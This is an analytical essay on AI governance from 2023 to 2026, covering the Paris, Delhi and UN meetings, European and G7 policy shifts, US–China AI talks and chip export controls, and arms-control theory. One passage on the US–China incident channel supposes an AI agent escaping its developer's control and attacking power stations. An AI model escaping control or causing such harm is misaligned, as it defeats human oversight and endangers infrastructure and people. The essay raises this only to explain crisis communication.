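France had decided to make safety less prominent well before the US election. Ministers at the Seoul summit were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024. That July, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, told the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that "safety" tended to focus on risks and kept people from "being on the front foot". She wanted to talk about jobs, cancer detection, and access to data and computing power for countries with little AI of their own.

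Bouverot also said it was time to "stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments". But when the host asked how to turn such commitments into global rules, she proposed setting technical standards and publishing test results, and did not mention a treaty.

The plans changed little after that. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* says that contact groups met from the summer of 2024 and lists five themes: public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. On 2 January 2025, Euronews (2025) reported from minutes of the preparations that France had three main deliverables in mind: a platform to help countries build AI capacity, work on sustainable AI, and a clearer picture of existing governance initiatives. These did not include thresholds for severe risks. South Korea and Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit, led the group on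 trust, where the Seoul pledge would most naturally have fitted.

France also wanted investment. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the larger attendance made consensus much harder but suited France's aim of attracting money to its AI sector. Macron announced €109 billion in AI investment.

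French commercial interests began to reshape policy in 2023. Kraus writes that France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then reversed itself within about eighteen months. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy together opposed binding rules for these models and argued for self-regulation, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Between France's proposal and its reversal, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the Paris start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and a founding member of Macron's party, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Neuillé (2025) writes in *From Safety To Action* that France tried to weaken the act until the last minute and then voted for it.

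All of this happened under Biden, so it is good evidence that a government can turn against AI rules because of its own industry, without prompting from a Trump administration. It is weaker evidence about red lines, because the rules France fought in 2023 would have cost Mistral money straight away, while a ban on models that copy themselves without permission would probably have cost it very little. In May 2024, as Neuillé notes, France issued a joint declaration with China that covered AI safety and existential risk, so Macron's government was still willing to discuss catastrophic dangers, at least in non-binding texts.

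### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, describes the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. A speaker in the opening session told delegates that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. Scientists discussed the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, in a back room. Presentations of company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme had no follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to publish by the time of the Paris summit. The French hosts controlled the programme, so these omissions were their choice.

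Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* saying the United States insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. If the report is right, the new administration removed safety language that France might otherwise have kept.

On the second day Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries for burdensome regulations, including EU laws on data protection and online platforms. The United States then declined to sign and gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Many observers suspected the administration disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion.

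Britain also refused to sign the declaration, but its stated reason was nearly the opposite. Baroness Twycross, a minister, wrote to a fellow peer that the declaration had lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and had not dealt with the harder questions about national security (Twycross (2025)). Downing Street said at the time, "This isn’t about the US" (The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025)). But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

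Britain's next steps fit both readings. It kept its institute for testing frontier models and renamed it to stress security. But the institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, subjects the Trump administration viewed with suspicion. Later that month *The Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying an AI bill partly to stay aligned with Washington. The delay is better evidence of American influence than the refusal to sign.

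The refusals to sign the declaration did not block any actual limits, because it prohibited nothing. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China and the EU. The signatories called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities (DW (2025)).

### Changes in Britain, the EU, Japan and the G7

The table dates the main changes against the US election in November 2024 and the inauguration in January 2025.

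| Who | What changed | When | Pressure from the Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | Opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models | Late 2023, before both | Not in office |
| France | Took "safety" out of the summit's title | By May 2024, before both | Not in office |
| Britain | Published a plan to speed up the use of AI | January 2025, between the two | Not in office |
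| Britain | Renamed its AI Safety Institute and delayed an AI bill | February 2025, after both | Ministers reportedly wanted to align with it |
| EU | Decided to drop a draft directive on liability for AI | February 2025, after both | Vance was attacking EU technology laws |
| Japan | Passed a law to promote AI research and use | May 2025, after both | None established |
| G7 | Issued an AI statement without the word "safety" | June 2025, after both | Washington helped to agree the text |
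| EU | Postponed duties for high-risk AI systems | Proposed November 2025, final in summer 2026 | Lobbying and tariff threats |

In several cases, the reasons for the change are older than the decision, which weakens the contingent explanation even though most of the changes came after the inauguration. Britain's new Labour government commissioned its growth plan in July 2024. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, told the European Commission in a report on competitiveness that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told Maddyness before the Paris summit that Europe had a new way of talking about competitiveness in AI, "though it’s not so new in France". Japan led the G7's work on AI risks in 2023 but preferred voluntary rules even then, and it had joined Biden's negotiators in threatening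 not to sign an AI treaty that applied to private companies.

The United States did put pressure on the EU. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". In February 2025, Kraus reports, Trump ordered officials to plan tariffs and other responses to foreign measures that harmed American companies, such as taxes on digital services. His administration also lobbied against carrying out the AI Act. When the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute that year, it told the institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

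The most important European retreat came after this pressure began. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the EU deferred the AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The main starting date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Washington wanted weaker rules, but so did many European companies and governments. Sweden's prime minister, for example, had called in 2025 for a pause. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay. Under a President Harris, there would probably still have been European complaints but no tariff threats.

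The EU also kept some of its limits on AI. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and its transparency rules in August 2026. The act's outright bans, the closest thing to red lines in EU law, had applied since February 2025 and stayed in force when the EU delayed the high-risk obligations. European governments wanted to spare their companies paperwork, but they might still have accepted a short list of international prohibitions. The tariff threats don't show whether they would have, because there was no draft treaty on frontier AI for Washington to oppose.

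American influence is easiest to see in the G7, whose leaders issue only statements they can all accept. Their 2023 code of conduct for developers covered the risk of "self-replicating" models. In June 2025 their main worries about AI were strain on power grids and people being left out. A year later, at Évian in France, they invited AI executives to lunch and called for stronger protection of children online. The leaders' texts did not mention the process that had produced the 2023 code, although digital ministers had updated its reporting system only weeks earlier. The G7 would very likely have kept discussing severe risks under a Democratic president, since Biden's White House had done much to shape the code. But the code was voluntary, and nothing suggests that the members were preparing to make it binding.

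### The Delhi summit

The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did the rest of the G7 and China. News reports on the last day counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) later put the total at 89 countries and the EU.

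They made no concrete commitments. The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, which include training people, widening access to AI, and making systems trustworthy and energy-efficient. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had rejected global governance of AI at the UN the previous September, told the summit that the United States still "totally" rejected it. He also offered American chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted more control over their own AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

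The Trump administration seems to have stayed out of the Paris text because it objected to the wording and the politics. Neither that text nor the Delhi one a year later limited what developers could do, so joining would not have created any obligation for it to avoid.

India had its own reasons for playing down safety. It was the first country in the Global South to host the summit series, it opened the event to about 300,000 people, and it wanted to show how AI could improve public services. Brookings attributes the wider shift from safety to adoption to a fear in much of the world of being shut out of AI by cost, regulation, or systems that do not fit local needs. A different US president would not have made computing power cheaper in poorer countries. Safety would probably still have been a secondary theme in Delhi, though a Harris delegation might have secured a paragraph on severe risks.

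### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency (IISD). Global Partners Digital (2026), a human-rights group, had also asked the co-chairs to include AI red lines in the official outcome.

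The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of emerging agreement: the promise of AI for development, gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and protection of children, and the need for cooperation (UN). Red lines were not among them. This does not prove that most governments opposed red lines, because a few objectors are enough to keep a subject off such a list.

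The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, are more informative. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments could have answered differently without US approval. Many of them lack the computers and trained people to use AI at all, and they evidently considered that more urgent.

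Washington sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's speech differed less from hers than the EU's reputation might suggest. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, described an "AI-first approach" in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He warned of a "race to the bottom" and of AI being used as a weapon to find weaknesses in power grids. He proposed independent evidence, information-sharing and continued dialogue, but did not ask for binding international limits. The EU could have asked for them without risking being held to a treaty, since the Dialogue was a forum for discussion, not for negotiating texts.

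### Whether governments anticipated Trump, or missed American leadership

Governments can react to an election before it happens. Bouverot gave her interview on 19 July 2024, two days before Biden withdrew from the race, when Trump was ahead in most polls. She said the French did not know who would win. Anyone planning a summit for February 2025 had good reason to choose subjects that would suit either winner and to avoid new commitments on safety.

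Anticipation of a Trump victory may explain part of the Paris agenda, but it doesn't fit the earlier evidence well. France turned against rules for general-purpose models a year before the election, and it had an obvious motive to protect Mistral, a French AI company. It had also changed the summit's title by May 2024. Anticipation is a more plausible explanation for decisions made between the summer of 2024 and the inauguration. The most useful evidence would be internal papers in which officials gave a likely Trump victory as their reason.

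A better defence of the contingent explanation is that other governments lost interest because nobody was leading. A country that restrains its own AI companies while the United States does not may fall further behind, so even a government worried about AI has reason to wait. Kraus suggests that some democracies were thinking this way. Participants in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues in July 2026 agreed that American engagement would improve the odds of progress in any multilateral forum.

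Washington also had a great deal of leverage. In June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. At the summit where they joined, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth. Tanner and colleagues report that many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held back the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5. A President Harris could have used the same dependence to win support for limits.

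Biden had much of this leverage in 2024, though, and did not use it to press allies to turn severe-risk thresholds into obligations. His officials signed the Seoul pledge and, that autumn, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The allies' inaction in those months therefore cannot be blamed on American indifference to safety, though a lack of American interest in binding rules may have contributed. A successor who pushed for such rules might have found the allies more willing to accept them.

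French policy shows how quickly a government's willingness to accept limits could return. France asked for EU rules on general-purpose models, opposed them in 2023, and sidelined safety at its own summit in February 2025. It returned to safety in November 2026 with the Paris Declaration. France's position changed too often to be a lasting condition, and it seems to have depended on how alarming AI looked and how much French companies stood to lose. By the autumn of 2026, a willing American president would therefore have had more potential partners than the record of 2025 suggests. But the governments that signed that autumn's declarations opened no treaty talks among themselves.

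## US–China talks on AI under Biden and Trump

A binding agreement covering most of the strongest models would need both the United States and China. The two governments have discussed AI directly under both Biden and Trump, and Xi Jinping has led China throughout. Comparing the two periods therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of changing the American president, although AI was also far more capable in 2026 than in 2024 and had alarmed many more people.

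Under Biden, the United States and China held one round of talks on AI and issued one specific statement, on nuclear weapons. Under Trump, they had no official discussions of AI for more than a year, then discussed it at three summits in 2026. Neither president obtained a legal obligation or a way to check compliance, and neither is known to have asked for either.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva for a day on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the US delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included science, economic planning and internet regulation officials.

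The Americans wanted to compare approaches to AI risk and to complain about misuse of AI, including by China. They said beforehand that they did not expect a joint statement and would not negotiate over US controls on technology exports. The Chinese wanted to discuss those controls. According to their account of the meeting, they protested sternly against American restrictions and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Each government published its own summary describing the talks as constructive.

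In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing, and the Chinese account of his trip said the two sides would hold a second round "at an appropriate time". They had not done so when Biden left office five months later.

The American election probably contributed, since Chinese officials had little reason to negotiate with an administration that might soon leave office. The disagreement over exports was a more lasting obstacle. It was China's main grievance, but Washington had ruled out discussing it, so Beijing had little to gain from a second meeting. Relations were also poor in other areas, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

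A Harris presidency could have ended the uncertainty about the election. Harris would have been much less likely than Trump to negotiate over chip export controls, because the Biden administration, in which she was vice president, had imposed them.

### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment.

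The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the closest the two countries have come to a red line on AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so about six and a half months later, while it was refusing to discuss nuclear arms control more generally.

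Neither side gave up much by making the promise. The United States already required human involvement in nuclear decisions, and nothing suggests that Chinese leaders were planning to delegate theirs to a machine. The statement also covered only the decision itself, so a president could make it in person while relying on an AI system that had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The earlier American policy also covered the actions that inform such a decision.

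Biden could perhaps have turned the statement into an executive agreement, but he had nine weeks left in office and Trump had already won the election. A Harris administration would have had time to try. However, the two governments had taken a year after Woodside to agree on one specific sentence about something neither wanted to do. At that pace, two more years of talks might have produced a few more such statements, but a binding ban on dangerous model behaviour would have been much harder to agree.

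### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, but they announced no talks on AI. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026.

The visit's main product was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two presidents agreed to build such a relationship, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington presented the agreement as a set of deals, and Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

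The meeting produced little on AI. In *Forum*, a discussion published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, specialists were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve and noted that important questions about semiconductors remained unresolved. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals of any kind and no change in strategic competition. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and argued that the meeting had given dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework.

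The rivalry continued around the summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American firms.

### Washington, September 2026

The next meeting produced more on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, prepared for it at trade talks in the United States the weekend before Xi arrived. China's commerce ministry later said that at those talks the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva 28 months earlier.

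Both governments published the results of the state visit of 23–25 September, and their texts largely match. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

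The American version differs mainly in vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, and so announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese list calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not use the new term at all. The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account of what the other has agreed to.

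The incident channel is the most practical result of these meetings. Suppose an American company loses control of one of its AI agents, and the agent starts attacking Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might take this for an American cyberattack and retaliate. US officials could prevent that by promptly telling them through the channel that the agent has escaped and how to stop it.

Such a message depends on decisions made in advance. Berkowitz notes that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each would give. By mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow,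 which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 with a signed memorandum and an annex specifying the circuits and terminals.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length, and he described the understanding in three ways:

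- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Rules based on these descriptions would have very different effects. Read literally, a rule about any military decision would forbid the automatic modes of American air defences such as Patriot. A rule about launching major operations would permit those modes, along with most autonomous weapons, because a human general could order an offensive and let drones choose every target. "Involvement" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, since a person who watches a screen is arguably involved.

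The Chinese account does not confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

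Chinese officials may have accepted the military point in private and left it out of a short summary. Bessent may also have made a general remark about human control sound more specific than it was. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding had no visible effect on American policy elsewhere. In Geneva that same week, the United States was still arguing that any instrument on autonomous weapons should be non-binding.

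### Whether the dialogue has met, and what comes in December

If the September trade talks count, the dialogue has met once. The November session is harder to confirm. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The session was still due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate meeting of officials. The presidents' conversation may have replaced it, or it may have been postponed.

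Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of that meeting. The two governments have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government has announced that it will seek a binding AI agreement at the meeting.

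### The results side by side

| Meeting | Subject | Precision | Written form | Legal force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI risks in general | No commitments | Separate summaries | None | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | One decision named; "human control" left undefined | Same commitment in both governments' accounts | None | None |
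| Beijing, May 2026 | Communication about AI risks | Low | Separate summaries | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Next date set; no threshold for alerts | Matching official lists, with different names for AI | None | None; each side decides what to report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Varies with Bessent's wording | Bessent's interview; no mention of military decisions in the Chinese account | None | None |

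The last two columns barely change, so the two presidents' records on binding limits are nearly identical. The United States and China were not negotiating a treaty when Trump changed US policy, so the change did not interrupt one.

Biden obtained the more precise promise, and both governments put it in writing. Trump obtained an arrangement for sharing warnings, which Biden never had, although it is unclear whether it works yet. Trump also gave AI to his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while Biden had left it to security officials and diplomats. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, have their presidents' attention and can trade one concession for another. But a dispute over soybeans or tariffs could now end the AI talks as well.

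The change in president most clearly affected timing. Sixteen months passed between Trump's inauguration and the Beijing summit. Brookings had expected Harris to continue the dialogue with China, and Chinese officials had already agreed in principle to a second round, so she would quite likely have held one in 2025. That would have given the two sides longer to work out details such as the threshold for an alert, but it would still have fallen well short of what the red-lines campaigners wanted.

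### Chip export controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The controls cost American companies so much money that no administration would keep them just for show, which makes them a useful measure of rivalry.

| Date | President | What changed | China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Licences required for the most powerful AI chips and for tools to make advanced chips | Tighter |
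| October 2023 | Biden | New limits cover the weaker chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Biden | Controls extended to high-bandwidth memory and to about 140 more companies | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden | A worldwide licensing system for chips, due to take effect in May | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump | Licences required for the H20, Nvidia's latest chip for the Chinese market | Tighter |
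| May 2025 | Trump | Biden's worldwide system cancelled before it took effect | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Trump | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump | Sales of the much stronger H200 allowed, for 25 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump | New curbs, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power | Tighter |

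Biden's officials repeatedly revised the export rules as companies found ways round them. The 2022 limits, for example, depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The 2023 rules restricted those versions by measuring processing power differently.

Trump's record is much less consistent. He approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China over the objections of many in Congress who wanted a harder line. The H200 is several times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's 2023 rules. But on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese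 models. Sullivan had reasoned similarly in 2022, when he called for as large a lead as possible.

The controls therefore survived the change of president, as the structural explanation predicts, but their strictness depended on who was president. Since Trump could allow H200 sales to China, he could also have offered chips in return for commitments on AI safety. Instead, he asked for a share of the revenue and announced no safety conditions.

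It is unclear how much such an offer would have achieved. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that American curbs only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing has decided to do without American chips, offering access to them would give the United States less leverage than it would have in 2023.

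### China's support for UN-led rules

For several years, China has presented itself as the great power that wants global AI governance. In October 2023, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions at the UN about a new international institution. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese diplomats repeated the call for the UN to lead. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate. On these statements alone, the United States looks like the only obstacle.

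China has joined broad texts such as the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris and Delhi summit declarations, but it declined to join the more specific ones, including the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risks, the 2024 blueprint on military AI and the two declarations on frontier models in autumn 2026. The Biden administration signed the Seoul plan and endorsed the blueprint, so China cannot have been waiting for the United States to go first.

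This test is somewhat unfair, because Western governments drafted most of those texts and China had good reason to distrust rules written by its competitors. China's votes at the UN are a better guide. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons, although they came from the forum it says should lead and called for little more than discussion. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapon an army might want.

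Xi's remarks on AI at the White House in September were also modest. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he called for continued dialogue, human control of AI and joint efforts to prevent its misuse. The passage on AI does not mention a treaty, forbidden behaviours or inspections. Xi also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like a polite request to lift the chip controls.

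Part of the UN's appeal for Beijing is that every member has one vote and most members are developing countries. China has also been courting those countries directly. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference there. This does not prove that the Chinese government is insincere about AI risk, but the government has never had to show what it would accept, because Washington has always refused first. For example, nobody has presented Xi with a draft treaty that would let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

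The Lima statement is the important exception to China's preference for general language. China accepted the statement's specific terms, presumably because they restricted both countries equally, described what both already did and required no inspections. Few of the proposed red lines for frontier models meet all three conditions.

### Two readings of 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration refused to sign even a general declaration on AI in Paris. By September 2026 it had agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, its main rival. These facts support two different conclusions about how much a president matters.

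According to one reading, any president would have responded to events as Trump did. AI systems became dangerous enough in 2026 that even an administration hostile to AI rules wanted a way to warn Beijing about an accident. If Biden and Trump both ended up with talks and unverified statements about human control despite their very different views, their shared incentives probably mattered more than those views. This favours the structural explanation, though structural conditions can change.

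Leaders may instead have considerable latitude. The rivalry with China was as intense in 2026 as in 2025, but Trump went from no talks to three summits. He and Xi exchanged visits in less than half a year, which the Chinese foreign ministry called unprecedented. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Trump first ignored the subject of AI and later took it up, so the structural conditions did not dictate his choice, and a more committed president could perhaps have gone further.

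Alarm about AI may not have been the main reason for the talks. Officials held the September dialogue during a round of trade negotiations that also covered tariffs, drugs and pandas. Trump and Xi both wanted to extend their trade truce, and a conversation about AI was easy to add to the agenda. If the truce was the main motive, the talks are better evidence of the state of US–China relations than of either government's fear of AI.

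Experts disagreed about how much the September summit had achieved. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a discussion on the website War on the Rocks, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called the visit "pageantry and procrastination", while others stressed the significance of Trump treating Xi as an equal. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were also more positive than Cooper. They saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

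Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that binding mutual rules on AI were "currently off the table" and that neither side wanted to slow development. He doubted that the incident channel would be of much use, because China finds it difficult to share information and communicate in a crisis. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

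Bresnick's reasons for the modest result include both US leadership and structural causes. On leadership, he blames Trump for pushing to accelerate AI despite warnings from Silicon Valley. On structure, he says that China suspects American talk of safety is a way to lock it into second place, and that Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks itself. A President Harris would have faced the same suspicion, and perhaps more of it, because the Biden administration discussed AI safety while cutting off China's chips.

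Both readings can be right if they apply to different decisions. Trump's change of course is good evidence that a president can decide whether, when and through which officials to talk to China about AI. It is much weaker evidence that a president could have obtained a binding agreement, because talks require a president to give up little, and Trump was still refusing new guardrails while he held talks. ChinaTechNews.com notes that in September he attributed his reluctance to wanting to preserve American leadership.

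No one can know what would have happened if a US president had seriously sought an agreement. The United States could have tested whether China's support for global rules was real by offering to relax the chip controls in exchange for verified limits on the most dangerous AI behaviour. Biden treated the controls as non-negotiable and Trump negotiated over them for money, so China's support was never tested in this way.

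## What theories of arms control and leadership predict

Research on other rivals and leaders gives some indirect evidence of what a serious American offer to China might have achieved. Political scientists have studied why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons, and economists have measured how much a change of leader affects a country.

### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals would both be better off if they spent less and kept the same relative strength, yet they seldom agree to do so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a government can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. The paper tries to explain why governments refuse inspections.

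They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team checking a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps one side defeat the other.

Coe and Vaynman work this out in a model of two states. State A does the monitoring and State B might arm, though Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both can arm. The argument runs as follows:

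1. Without an agreement, B tries to arm, because a stronger B could demand more from A in their disputes. A may respond by arming too, or by attacking.
2. An agreement would save both of them these costs. A can use part of the saving to reward B for not arming, and can stop the reward if B cheats.
3. B complies only if the reward it risks losing outweighs the advantage it might gain.
4. If A's satellites and spies can detect cheating reliably enough, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in.
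5. Inspections may also improve A's chances in a war or an arms race. If they improve them too much, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this and refuses.

The third step has a mathematical form. B complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to build the weapon, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A had caught and punished B. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes the next round count a little less than this one.

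With invented values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 4 and G = 10, monitoring has to catch at least 34 percent of unfinished attempts per round. If the weapon is more decisive and G rises to 14, the minimum rises to 59 percent. The fifth step sets a maximum level of monitoring, and an agreement is possible only if the minimum does not exceed it.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be available, even if cheating would be quick and decisive. Rivalry alone therefore does not rule out an agreement. Anyone who uses this theory to defend the structural explanation has to show that checking an AI agreement between the United States and China would expose dangerous secrets.

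### The historical evidence, and where leaders come in

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though, as investigators later found, it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors away from his palaces whether or not they held weapons.

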